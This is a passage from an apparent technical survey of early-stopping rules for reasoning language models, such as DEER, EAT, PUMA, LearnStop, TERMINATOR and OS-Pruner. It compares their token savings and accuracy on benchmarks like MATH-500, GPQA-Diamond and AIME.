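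| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, half | Qwen3-8B, nine in ten | Qwen3-32B, half | Qwen3-32B, nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 384 | 768 | 256 | 512 |
| MATH-500 | 768 | 3,336 | 512 | 3,072 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0 | 3,072 | 0 | 2,048 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1,536 | 7,524 | 1,024 | 5,835 |

On MMLU-Pro, at least half of the answers settle at zero tokens, meaning the model picks the right option before reasoning and repeats it at every later probe. On GPQA-Diamond, which is also multiple-choice, one in ten answers settles only after 5,835 tokens for Qwen3-32B and 7,524 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 2,048 and 3,072 on MMLU-Pro.

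These late answers make it hard to choose a fixed budget for GPQA-Diamond. Half of the answers settle within about 1,500 tokens, but a budget that keeps nearly all of them must be several times larger.

The exact figures for GPQA-Diamond are uncertain because each model answered only about 120 questions correctly, so the slowest tenth is about 12 questions. Late settling points are also imprecise because checkpoints beyond 4,096 tokens are at least 2,048 tokens apart.

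### Answers that only look settled

Early in a trace, repeated agreement between probes often does not mean that the answer has settled. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, generated 1,500 traces with R1-Qwen-7B, three for each MATH-500 problem, and probed them every 64 tokens. They looked for the first point at which three probes in a row agreed and contained no hedging words such as "wait". Of the 1,500 traces, 1,477 had such a point. The answer there was correct only 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the same traces ran to the end.

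In 736 of the 1,500 traces, the probes agreed on an answer that the model later abandoned, and 84.2% of those traces still ended with the correct answer. On one problem, ten probes in a row returned 37, but the model later reached the correct answer, 46.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that when three trial answers in a row first matched, the answer was wrong in 64% of cases on average across five models and five benchmarks.

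Early agreement may mean only that the model is repeating a premature answer, as it did on the question about Allen's age. To test this, Mo and colleagues probed the same partial traces with two differently worded prompts. If the model had already settled on a wrong answer, both prompts should usually have produced it. The two prompts produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third.

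This helps explain why Kang and colleagues found much less change. The first answer a model states in its reasoning is nearly as accurate as its final answer, while the first answer that three probes agree on can be 40 points less accurate. A stated answer usually follows some derivation, which a forced answer may lack.

### Reversals

More reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, called a reversal here. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often reversals happen with five models on eight benchmarks. They applied ten stopping methods to the same saved traces, so each trace could yield several answers from different points. For each correct answer, they calculated the share of later answers from the same trace that were wrong, then averaged these shares.

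The table shows the lowest and highest rates among the five models. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, HaluEval contains yes-or-no questions about factual errors, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Benchmark | Lowest reversal rate | Highest reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 0.83% (gpt-oss-20b) | 9.63% (Gemma 4 E4B) |
| GSM8K | 1.36% (gpt-oss-20b) | 7.80% (Qwen3.5-9B) |
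| MATH-500 | 1.57% (R1-Qwen3-8B) | 5.22% (Gemma 4 E4B) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.95% (Qwen3.5-9B) | 19.46% (Gemma 4 E4B) |
| MMLU-Pro | 6.00% (gpt-oss-20b) | 13.06% (R1-Qwen3-8B) |
| TruthfulQA | 10.05% (gpt-oss-20b) | 16.87% (Qwen3.5-4B) |
| HaluEval | 3.13% (Gemma 4 E4B) | 20.59% (R1-Qwen3-8B) |
| LiveCodeBench | 8.28% (Qwen3.5-9B) | 17.90% (R1-Qwen3-8B) |

These rates are shares of later answers, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model ends up wrong on 20% of questions. Reversals are rarer in maths than on most of the other benchmarks, probably in part because a model can guess the right option on a multiple-choice question and then reason its way to a wrong one.

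Chance also produces reversals. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so two answers from the same point in a trace can differ. The rates above also depend on where the ten methods happened to stop. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a second test on some of the models and questions, in which they chose stopping points at random and generated eight answers at each. They compared the share of correct answers, p, at every pair of points in a trace and calculated

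A = the average of max(p(earlier) − p(later), 0) over all pairs.

A is the average fall in accuracy, with every rise counted as zero, so chance alone makes it positive. If a model had a 50% chance of being right at both points, comparing eight answers from each would give an average fall of about 10 points.

To estimate this noise, Nguyen and colleagues fitted the closest non-decreasing sequence to the observed accuracies and simulated new answers from it. The observed falls exceeded the simulated ones by an average of 1.17 percentage points, and by 3.56 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. Some reversals are therefore real, but the average effect beyond noise is small.

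In one case, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning first identified two options of a TruthfulQA question as correct. It then raised a possible exception for trade secrets and dropped one of the options, and accuracy did not recover at later stopping points.

Other reversals don't show up in the written reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues examined 56 switches between right and wrong forced answers in 14 traces where such switches were frequent. In 23 of them, the answer written in the reasoning stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra drafted the labels, and people checked them. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some reversals come from how the model turns its reasoning into an answer.

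On maths problems, reasoning models correct wrong answers much more often than they abandon right ones. Mo and colleagues applied a strict agreement rule, which required 12 matching probes in a row, to 3,420 traces from two models. It stopped 216 traces on an answer the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of these, the model would have corrected a wrong answer, and in 16 it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The other 45 would have gone from one wrong answer to another. Stopping early to keep a model from abandoning right answers can therefore lose more correct answers than it saves.

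### The hindsight oracle

A hindsight oracle shows how much accuracy a model could gain if someone who knew the right answer chose when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues tested 12 fixed budgets, from 512 to 32,768 thinking tokens, and for each question picked the smallest one that gave a correct answer. The table compares the oracle's accuracy with that of full reasoning.

| Model | Maths and science | Programming | Factual accuracy |
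|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.4% → 70.3% | 41.5% → 44.3% | 55.9% → 60.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% → 89.4% | 51.0% → 62.4% | 61.1% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% → 86.5% | 42.4% → 51.8% | 56.9% → 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% → 89.1% | 53.0% → 62.4% | 63.5% → 74.3% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.6% → 85.3% | 38.2% → 51.4% | 54.0% → 73.0% |

The oracle also uses fewer tokens than full reasoning, but it overstates what a real stopping rule could achieve because it counts a question as correct if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that guessed independently among four options at every budget would be right at least once 97% of the time (1 − 0.75¹²). Answers at neighbouring budgets come from the same reasoning, so the real effect is much smaller, but luck still raises the oracle's score. The same applies to programming, where a model that sometimes writes a working solution has 12 chances to do so.

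In Dong and colleagues' results on GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B returned the right option at some checkpoint but ended with a wrong one on 12.6% of questions, and Qwen3-32B did so on 14.1%. An oracle choosing among the checkpoints would get all of these questions right. A real stopping rule would have to recognise the right option when it appeared, without stopping on the many wrong provisional answers that the model later corrects.

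Brown and colleagues' hindsight stop is a stricter reference because it requires the answer to stay correct until the end of the trace. With a 16k-token limit on MATH-500, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy only from 94.0% to 95.4%. The gain comes from forcing an answer on traces that reach the limit. When the model finishes on its own, perfect stopping by this standard saves tokens but cannot improve accuracy, because an answer that stays correct to the end is also correct without early stopping.

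## Stopping rules that read the model's provisional answers

The rules in this section use simple signals, such as the model's confidence in its provisional answer or how often it has repeated that answer, to predict whether the answer has settled. Operators can add these rules to a reasoning model without retraining it.

### The general loop

Nguyen and colleagues break every early-stopping method into four parts: a choice of checkpoints, a signal, a stopping rule and a way of ending the reasoning. Together they form a loop:

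1. The model writes its reasoning until it reaches a checkpoint.
2. The software computes the signal from the trace so far, often by probing the model for a provisional answer.
3. If the signal passes the stopping rule, the software closes the reasoning and the model answers.
4. If it does not, the software discards the probe and the model continues from the same point.

If the model finishes before the rule stops it, its normal answer counts. A fixed budget is the simplest version of this loop, with one checkpoint and the token count as the signal.

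Checking more often can detect a finished answer sooner, but it also gives a wrong provisional answer more chances to pass. If a wrong answer had a 5% chance of passing each check and the checks were independent, it would pass at least one of 20 checks 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Checks on the same trace are not independent, so the actual probability is lower, but it still grows with the number of checks.

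After the software closes the reasoning, the model may keep working in its visible reply. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a failure of the stopping method, even if the answer is correct.

### Confidence in a trial answer

DEER, which Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced, places its checkpoints where the model writes "Wait". Reasoning models often use this word when they finish one line of thought and begin to recheck it or try another. The software replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer of n tokens. DEER's confidence in that answer is

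C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

where pᵢ is the probability of the most likely token at position i. If C is above 0.95, the software closes the reasoning. Otherwise, the model goes back to "Wait" and continues. On one problem about infinite sums, the model reached the answer in 1,037 tokens with DEER and in more than 5,000 without it.

The table shows results for two R1-distilled models with greedy decoding and a limit of 16,384 tokens.

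| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER | Mean length, full reasoning | Mean length, DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 86.0% | 87.4% | 1,731 | 975 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | GPQA-Diamond | 24.8% | 27.3% | 3,453 | 2,265 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 33.3% | 3,787 | 3,235 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | MATH-500 | 89.2% | 88.6% | 2,036 | 942 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 48.5% | 59.1% | 4,293 | 2,553 |
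| R1-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 63.3% | 5,818 | 3,839 |

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to 11 models and 10 benchmarks in the conference version of their paper. They report that traces were 19.1% to 80.1% shorter on average and that accuracy was 0.3 to 5.0 points higher.

Much of the accuracy gain in the table probably comes from a weak baseline. With full reasoning and greedy decoding, R1-Qwen-7B scored 24.8% on GPQA-Diamond, about what guessing would give, and 26.7% on the 2024 AIME. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* used random sampling, and the same model scored 49.0% and 50.0%. Greedy decoding can trap these models in loops, and Yang and colleagues show a case in which the model rechecked its work endlessly and never answered. DEER avoids this by forcing an answer, but a fixed budget would too. The main results in the 2025 version compare DEER only with full reasoning,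 so they cannot show how much of the gain came from choosing the stopping point well.

The choice of checkpoint word changes the results. Yang and colleagues also ran R1-Qwen-14B with checkpoints at "Alternatively", which is rarer than "Wait". On GPQA-Diamond, this split each trace into about 19 pieces instead of 49. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, but traces were 31% shorter than full reasoning, compared with 43% for "Wait". With fewer checkpoints, a wrong answer has fewer chances to pass, and each trial answer follows a longer, more complete piece of reasoning.

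DEER is less sensitive to the threshold, at least near the default. On MATH-500, thresholds from 0.94 to 0.97 gave similar results. A threshold of 0.9 lowered accuracy sharply and saved few extra tokens, while 1.0 lengthened the traces without improving accuracy.

DEER fails mainly by stopping on a confident wrong answer. Qwen3 models are especially prone to this, so the project's code repository, *DEER* (2025), uses a stricter version for them. It replaces the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which falls further when a few tokens are uncertain, and requires the model to write the end-of-thinking marker itself after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tests these conditions separately on MATH-500. Stopping whenever the model wrote the marker was more accurate than stopping on confidence alone. The model learned to write the marker in training, and the marker seems to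 be a better sign than confidence that the model has settled on its answer.

DEER shortened QwQ-32B's output by 24%, with three additional errors. Yang and colleagues found that inserting the marker did not reliably stop the model's reasoning. The model sometimes writes several of these markers in one trace, so one marker does not always mean that it has finished.

### Entropy after the closing marker

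EAT avoids generating a trial answer. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, append the end-of-thinking marker and "Final answer:" to a copy of the trace and look only at the probabilities for the next token. They summarise these as entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

EAT = −Σ p(i) log p(i), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

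If a model gives each of four options on a multiple-choice question a 25% probability, the entropy of its answer probabilities is 1.39. If it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Entropy usually starts high, falls as the model reasons, and levels off at about the point where accuracy stops improving.

EAT stops when the entropy becomes stable, which need not be at any particular level. After each paragraph n of the trace, the software updates a running mean M and a running variance V:

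M ← (1 − α)M + α × EAT

V ← (1 − α)V + α(EAT − M)²

Both start at zero, so the software corrects V by dividing it by 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. It ends the reasoning when the corrected variance falls below a threshold δ. Wang, McInerney and colleagues recommend α of about 0.2, which makes the variance depend mostly on the last five paragraphs.

The running variance delays stopping. With α = 0.2, V shrinks by at most a fifth per paragraph, even if the entropy has stopped changing, so a fall from 0.1 to 0.001 takes at least 21 paragraphs. This delay helps avoid stopping at a brief pause, but the model keeps writing for some time after the entropy has settled.

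Each EAT check takes about as much computation as generating one token, and less than 0.1 seconds on an 8,000-token trace. Generating a full probe answer takes more than 50 times as long. On MATH-500, EAT performed about as well as a confidence score similar to DEER's, which requires generating five tokens per check.

EAT is the only one of these rules whose own paper thoroughly compared it with fixed budgets. Wang, McInerney and colleagues tested 40 budgets, from 250 to 10,000 tokens, and 40 values of δ, then plotted accuracy against total tokens for both. They measured accuracy by averaging over many answers sampled at each stopping point. EAT needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy on every benchmark in this comparison, with the largest saving, 21%, on the 2025 AIME. This is smaller than the savings reported for other rules against full reasoning, as expected, because fixed budgets are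 a stronger baseline.

Even this comparison favours EAT on GPQA-Diamond, because it includes only questions that the model eventually got right in more than 80% of sampled answers. On questions the model cannot solve, the entropy often never settles, so EAT runs to the 10,000-token limit. An operator cannot remove those questions in advance, and a fixed budget would cut them off much sooner. The researchers suggest a second threshold for stopping when progress stalls. They also found that the single-step tool-calling questions they tried needed no reasoning, so they claim no advantage for EAT on them.

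Checking a single token can also miss a late correction. In Brown and colleagues' pie-chart problem, the provisional answer went from 107 to 106 and back. In models that split numbers into digits, both answers begin with the same token, so its entropy could be low while the last digit was still changing.

The stopping signal can come from a different model than the one doing the reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model successfully stopped the reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A 4-billion-parameter model on a local machine followed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and saved at least a minute on each of three AIME problems. This kind of monitoring requires the service to show the reasoning as the model writes it, which many commercial services do not do.

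### Agreement between consecutive answers

Liu and Wang's stopping rule probes the model for its provisional answer after every sentence and ends the reasoning when ten answers in a row are the same. It requires only the answers, not their probabilities.

The table shows the results for R1-Qwen-32B. Liu and Wang used 100 questions each from MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, and all 30 problems from the 2024 AIME.

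| Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, ten equal answers | Mean tokens, full reasoning | Mean tokens, ten equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 523 | 331 |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 236 | 193 |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 1,959 | 496 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 3,279 | 772 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 8,472 | 1,522 |

The rule works on factual questions, where reasoning adds little and can make answers worse. Asked who voices Nala in *The Lion King*, the model first considered the correct answer, Moira Kelly, then rejected it and moved on to Julie Kavner. Stopping early prevents some of these reversals.

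Accuracy drops sharply on harder questions because ten sentences may cover only a few hundred tokens, and answers that agree that early are often the same premature guess repeated. Requiring more matching answers would reduce these errors but would also delay stopping on easy questions. The GPQA-Diamond score is below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the early replies were probably not valid options.

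For their length baseline, Liu and Wang used a prompt asking the model to limit its reasoning to 100 words, which the model could ignore. They did not compare the rule with truncation at a fixed length. On MATH-500, the prompt gave R1-Qwen-32B 88.0% accuracy with 1,299 tokens. In their tests, stopping on agreement saved far more tokens than the prompt but lowered accuracy far more.

They also tried a method that does not use provisional answers. After many sentences, the end-of-thinking marker is already among the model's ten most likely next tokens, but the model tends to choose words such as "wait" or "but". The software therefore raises the marker's score, z, in the decoder:

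z ← z + 0.6 × (highest score − average score)

The increase is larger when the model assigns one next token a much higher probability than the others. On MATH-500, it halved the length of R1-Qwen-32B's output but lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 68.0%. It barely changed QwQ-32B's accuracy or output length.

Dynasor, a system by Fu and colleagues, also stops when the model's answers agree. It probes the model at regular intervals, looks for agreement over a window of several probes, and uses a measure named Certaindex to check how certain the model appears. Spacing the probes further apart makes chance agreement less likely, but the rule can still stop on a mistake that the model repeats for a while and would have corrected later.

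A stopping rule can also check agreement among several answers sampled at the same checkpoint. Wang, McInerney and colleagues sampled answers after each paragraph of reasoning and stopped when the number of different answers was small enough. On MATH-500, this worked well only with at least 16 samples per checkpoint. With fewer, the answers often agreed by chance and the rule stopped too soon. Generating 16 or more samples at each checkpoint used far more tokens than stopping early could save.

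### Redundant steps followed by an answer check

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* introduces PUMA, which waits until the model starts repeating itself before asking it for an answer. The researchers first measured how often stopping on simpler signals, checked after every reasoning step, would give a wrong answer. The answer was wrong 44% of the time when confidence first exceeded 0.95, and 64% of the time when the model gave the same answer three times in a row.

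With full reasoning, the model would have corrected 42% of the confident wrong answers and 55% of the repeated ones. Stopping at the first signal would therefore have lost a correct answer in roughly 19% of stops based on confidence and 35% of those based on agreement. On two harder benchmarks, the researchers varied the confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.97 and the required number of equal answers from one to eight, but found no setting that was both safe and efficient.

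DEER is more accurate than the confidence figures suggest because it checks the model's confidence only at "Wait". Checking after every step is much riskier. In the same researchers' tests, DEER's average accuracy was within about three points of full reasoning on the three models for which they give main results.

PUMA reduces the number of checks with a redundancy detector. The software groups the trace into steps of roughly 200 to 1,000 characters. A small embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares each step with the one before it. If the similarity score exceeds 0.35, the software flags the step as redundant and probes the model for an answer. It stops at the second flagged step if

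- the confidence in the first answer was above 0.98,
- both answers are the same, and
- the confidence has not fallen by more than 0.03.

A separate loop breaker handles traces that repeat themselves without passing this check. After 50 steps, it ends the reasoning if several steps in a row are redundant and the best answer so far has a confidence of at least 0.8.

The reasoning model needs no training, but the researchers trained the detector on about 700,000 examples built from other models' traces, in which language models had labelled steps as redundant or rewritten them to be redundant. On test examples, the average redundant step scored 0.333, just below the threshold, so PUMA deliberately lets some repetition pass. A missed repeat wastes tokens, while a false alarm could end useful reasoning.

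The table gives average accuracy over MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, two AIME contests and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems in maths and science. The percentages after the commas show the change in generated tokens, including those from all probes, compared with full reasoning.

| Method | R1-Qwen-7B | Nemotron-Nano-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| Ten equal answers (Liu and Wang) | 35.1%, −81.9% | 21.9%, −83.7% | 23.2%, −90.9% |
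| Dynasor | 45.9%, −36.6% | 58.3%, +4.7% | 79.7%, −3.0% |
| DEER | 57.9%, −21.5% | 61.2%, +30.7% | 81.3%, −22.4% |
| PUMA | 60.2%, −35.6% | 64.7%, −20.1% | 82.5%, −28.2% |

PUMA saved an average of 26.2% of tokens across the study's five models. The accuracy gains are less reliable than they look because the average counts each benchmark equally, giving the 30 problems of an AIME contest as much weight as all of MATH-500. R1-Qwen-7B gained 10 points on the 2024 AIME, which is three problems, but lost 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 2.0 on OlympiadBench. All three models in the table lost accuracy on OlympiadBench, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. PUMA probably keeps accuracy on maths about the same or slightly lowers it.

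The detector helps mainly by limiting probes. Without it, R1-Qwen-7B made 3.3 times as many probes and lost 4.1 points of accuracy, although it saved more tokens. Removing the confidence requirement lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, and removing the agreement requirement lowered it by 2.9. The loop breaker has little effect on accuracy because more than half of the traces it ends would have produced a wrong answer, but without it the token saving falls from 35.6% to 22.6%.

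PUMA also shortened the time per question, making R1-Qwen-7B 1.40 times as fast as with full reasoning and R1-Qwen-14B 1.28 times as fast. DEER was slower than full reasoning on both models. Yang and colleagues had found that DEER cut response time by 43% to 47%, but they measured this on MATH-500 and a 40-problem contest benchmark, where traces contain fewer checkpoints. DEER's overhead is worst when a model writes "Wait" often and rarely becomes confident. On GPQA-Diamond, Nemotron-Nano-8B generated about four times as many tokens with DEER as without it.

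PUMA still fails on late corrections. A model can repeat a wrong result in two similar steps, give the same confident answer both times and still find the error later. It can also make progress in steps that look alike, such as a series of similar cases, which a detector may mistake for repetition. Comparing each step with all earlier steps instead of only the previous one made this worse. It raised the average saving on two models from 27.9% to 41.9%, but turned a 1.3-point gain in accuracy into a 2.9-point loss.

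The main comparison includes prompts that ask for brief reasoning and the three other stopping rules in the table, but not a fixed budget with a forced answer. Dong and colleagues note that researchers usually compare early-stopping methods only with full reasoning, which leaves out fixed budgets, the simplest way to save tokens.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

DEER, EAT and PUMA all use thresholds set in advance, and a value that works well for one model or benchmark may work poorly for another. REFRAIN, from *Stop When Enough* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), looks for redundant reflection, in which the model goes back over its reasoning without adding anything, and adjusts its stopping threshold with a bandit algorithm.

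A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. It mostly picks the option that has worked best so far, but it tries the others often enough to detect if one of them is better. Here, the options are stopping thresholds, so the rule can become stricter or looser as results accumulate.

The payoff is hard to define because a service has no answer key for its users' questions. The algorithm has to judge each stop by substitutes such as the length of the trace or the model's confidence. If the model is often confident and wrong, a payoff based on confidence can teach the algorithm to stop too early. Adjusting the threshold automatically also does not solve the underlying problem that a model may repeat the same wrong result several times before it finds the mistake.

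### Long answers and code

These signals are easiest to use when the answer is a number or an option letter. Dong and colleagues, for example, end each probe at the first line break after the answer begins, or after 48 tokens, which leaves enough room for a maths result but not for a computer program.

Average confidence is less informative for longer answers such as programs, because most of their tokens are predictable. Suppose a trial program has 100 tokens, of which 95 have a probability of 0.999 and the five that determine whether it works have a probability of 0.3. The ordinary average is 0.964, so the program passes DEER's threshold of 0.95 even though the model has low confidence in those five tokens. The geometric mean is 0.941, which would narrowly fail. Yang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest testing only the key tokens.

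They nevertheless report good results on code with a threshold of 0.97. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, R1-Qwen-14B's traces were 62.7% shorter and its accuracy rose by 4.3 points. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use many software libraries, traces were 67.1% shorter and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* reports worse results for DEER on the harder contest problems of LiveCodeBench, where R1-Qwen-7B lost 2.2 points and saved only 1.6% of its tokens. Nemotron-Nano-8B saved 19.3% but lost 7.6 points.

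EAT has less information to use when the answer is a program, because the first token is almost no evidence of whether the rest will run. Wang, McInerney and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking a small model whether the reasoning so far is sufficient.

Stopping when provisional answers agree fails on programming tasks because two correct programs can differ in almost every line, so the software cannot simply compare their text. Writing a complete program at every checkpoint also takes many tokens. On LiveCodeBench, R1-Qwen-7B generated about three times as many tokens with Dynasor as with full reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 51.8% to 43.0%.

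PUMA works better because it prompts the model for a trial program only after the reasoning has become repetitive. It saved 19.0% of tokens with R1-Qwen-7B and 18.0% with Nemotron-Nano-8B, while accuracy fell by 1.5 and 0.5 points. The researchers raised the similarity threshold from 0.35 to 0.50 for these tests, so even a signal based on the reasoning itself needed a new setting for code.

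## Stopping rules learned from data

Developers can also use finished reasoning traces to train a predictor of when to stop. They check which points in each trace would have been good places to stop, then train the predictor to recognise similar points in new traces. The predictor can be a small classifier on the model's provisional answers, a network that takes the model's internal state as input, or the reasoning model itself.

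### A classifier on provisional answers

Dong and colleagues' LearnStop probes the model at up to 14 checkpoints between 0 and 12,288 thinking tokens and calculates eight features at each one.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the number of thinking tokens so far; position in the list of checkpoints |
| Confidence | Average log-probability of the tokens in the provisional answer; their average entropy |
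| Stability | Whether the answer repeats the previous one; how many times in a row it has appeared; its share of all answers so far |
| Backtracking | How often words such as "wait" occur in the reasoning so far |

A logistic regression combines the features f₁ to f₈ into a probability that stopping is safe:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁f₁ + … + c₈f₈)))

Training sets the constants b and c₁ to c₈. LearnStop stops at the first checkpoint where the probability exceeds a threshold.

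The training target in Dong and colleagues' work is whether stopping early would lose a correct answer, rather than the more obvious choice of whether the provisional answer is correct. Stopping loses a correct answer only if the provisional answer is wrong and full reasoning would have got the question right. The two targets therefore differ when both answers are wrong, because stopping then loses nothing.

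| Provisional answer | Answer after full reasoning | Target: answer is correct | Target: stopping loses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 1 |

When the model is going to fail a question anyway, a classifier trained on the correctness target learns to let it keep reasoning, whereas one trained on Dong and colleagues' target learns to stop it, which saves tokens without lowering accuracy.

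With at most 5% of questions lost, LearnStop saved an average of 22.7% of tokens over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 18.2% for the same classifier trained on correctness. The gap was largest for R1-Llama-8B on MMLU-Pro (23.9% against 7.6%), where the model gets 40% of questions wrong even with full reasoning. The classifier trained on correctness saved more in three of the 15 combinations, including the same model on MATH-500 (22.3% against 14.9%).

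Which features help also depends on the task. For the two Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, removing the confidence features reduced the saving by 9.7 points on average, and removing the length features reduced it by 5.6. On MMLU-Pro, LearnStop saved more without the confidence features for all four models, perhaps because a model can be confident in a multiple-choice guess that it later corrects.

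The classifier needs almost no compute, so most of the run-time overhead comes from the probes. A full Qwen3-8B trace on MATH-500 passes 9.6 checkpoints on average, and each probe takes about 11 tokens. That adds roughly 106 tokens to a trace of 4,309, if the server can reuse the reasoning it has already processed. Training requires labelled questions from the same task, and Dong and colleagues used 500 for most benchmarks.

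### Predictors on hidden states

A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes internally for each token it processes. A predictor that uses hidden states needs a probe only when it predicts that the model should stop, but it works only on models whose internals the operator can access.

Dong and colleagues tested a simple version, HiddenStop, which applies a logistic regression to the hidden state at each checkpoint. With Qwen3-8B and the same 5% limit, HiddenStop saved 14.1% of tokens on MATH-500 and 18.9% on MMLU-Pro, while LearnStop saved 25.2% and 26.0%. HiddenStop's classifier was weak, with an AUC of 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro.

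Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, use a larger predictor and far more data. Theirs is a copy of the reasoning model's last layer with a small output layer on top. For every thinking token, it predicts whether the model's final answer has already appeared in the trace. If i* is the position where the model first derives that answer, the target at position i is

y(i) = 1 if i ≥ i*, and 0 otherwise.

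Nagle and colleagues mark every position after i* with a 1 because a single 1 among thousands of 0s would be hard to learn. With only one 1, a predictor that always returned 0 would be almost perfectly accurate.

Finding i* is hard because the answer may appear in a trace by coincidence or in a different notation. Nagle and colleagues had another language model find and check the position in about 110,000 traces per reasoning model. It succeeded on about three quarters of them. The traces it failed on were longer (a median of 5,691 tokens against 3,037). In a manual check of 30 positions, 29 followed a real derivation. Generating and labelling the data for one model took about 1,416 GPU-hours.

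The software stops the model's reasoning when most of the last ten predictions are positive. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The other method in the table, Thought Calibration by Wu and colleagues, applies simpler classifiers to hidden states. Yang and colleagues tested DEER on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks.

| Benchmark | TERMINATOR, accuracy | TERMINATOR, thinking tokens kept | Thought Calibration, accuracy | Thought Calibration, thinking tokens kept |
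|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91% | 45% | 90.1% | 94% |
| HumanEval | 96% | 70% | 71.8% | 93% |
| AIME 2025 | 69% | 71% | 65.8% | 82% |
| GPQA | 56% | 86% | 52.6% | 79% |

TERMINATOR is more accurate than Thought Calibration on all four benchmarks and keeps fewer tokens on three. The comparison favors TERMINATOR, though, because Nagle and colleagues trained Thought Calibration's classifiers only on the small s1 dataset. Their main comparison also doesn't include a fixed budget.

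The extra layer slows Qwen3-8B from 151.5 to 135.2 tokens per second, but the shorter traces cut the average response time from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds on MATH-500 questions processed one at a time.

TERMINATOR stops 6 or 7 tokens after the answer first appears in most MATH-500 traces, close to the minimum delay that the vote allows. On GPQA it usually stops later than necessary, and on AIME 2025 it tends to stop too early when the answer appears in the last fifth of the trace, which happens in 34% of cases. The target also doesn't account for traces that switch to another answer and then switch back. In the pie-chart problem, it would already be 1 at the first 107, even though stopping during the brief switch to 106 would give the wrong answer.

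### OS-Pruner and the price of a token

A predictor of correctness doesn't weigh the benefit of further reasoning against its cost. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, treat the decision as an optimal stopping problem, in which a policy chooses after each paragraph whether to stop or pay for another one. The reward for stopping after paragraph i is

r(i) = A(i) − λL(i),

where A(i) is 1 if the forced answer at that point is correct and 0 if not, L(i) is the number of tokens so far, and λ is the price of a token. With λ = 0.00005, another 1,000 tokens cost 0.05, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 points.

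The policy gives a probability π(i) of stopping after paragraph i. To stop there, it must have continued at every earlier paragraph, so the stopping time τ has the distribution

P(τ = i) = (1 − π(1)) × (1 − π(2)) × … × (1 − π(i−1)) × π(i).

For example, if the stopping probabilities after the first three paragraphs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the policy stops after the third with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Training maximises the average reward, which is the sum of P(τ = i) × r(i) over all paragraphs i.

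Ehab and colleagues prove that a rule based only on the chance that the current answer is correct can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Suppose two kinds of trace are equally common, and the provisional answer has a 10% chance of being right in both. In the first kind, one more token makes the answer certain. In the second, the model writes thousands more tokens and still gets it wrong. A correctness threshold must treat both kinds the same way. If the penalty for the useless tokens is large enough, its best option is to stop both, for a reward of 0.1, while a policy that continues only the first kind gets about 0.55. The proof assumes that the policy can tell the two kinds apart, which a trained predictor may not be able to do. LearnStop's target handles the hopeless trace correctly, but it does not penalize the tokens a promising one needs.

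OS-Pruner's predictor is a fine-tuned copy of the reasoning model's last two layers with a small output layer, and it runs only at the end of each paragraph. The reasoning model does not change. Ehab and colleagues forced an answer after every paragraph of their training traces, so they knew the reward for every stopping point and did not have to generate new traces as the policy changed. They used about 40,000 maths problems, and preparing the data for R1-Qwen-7B took about four days on four GPUs. When λ was low from the start, the policy learned only to continue to the end, so they began with a higher λ and lowered it in stages.

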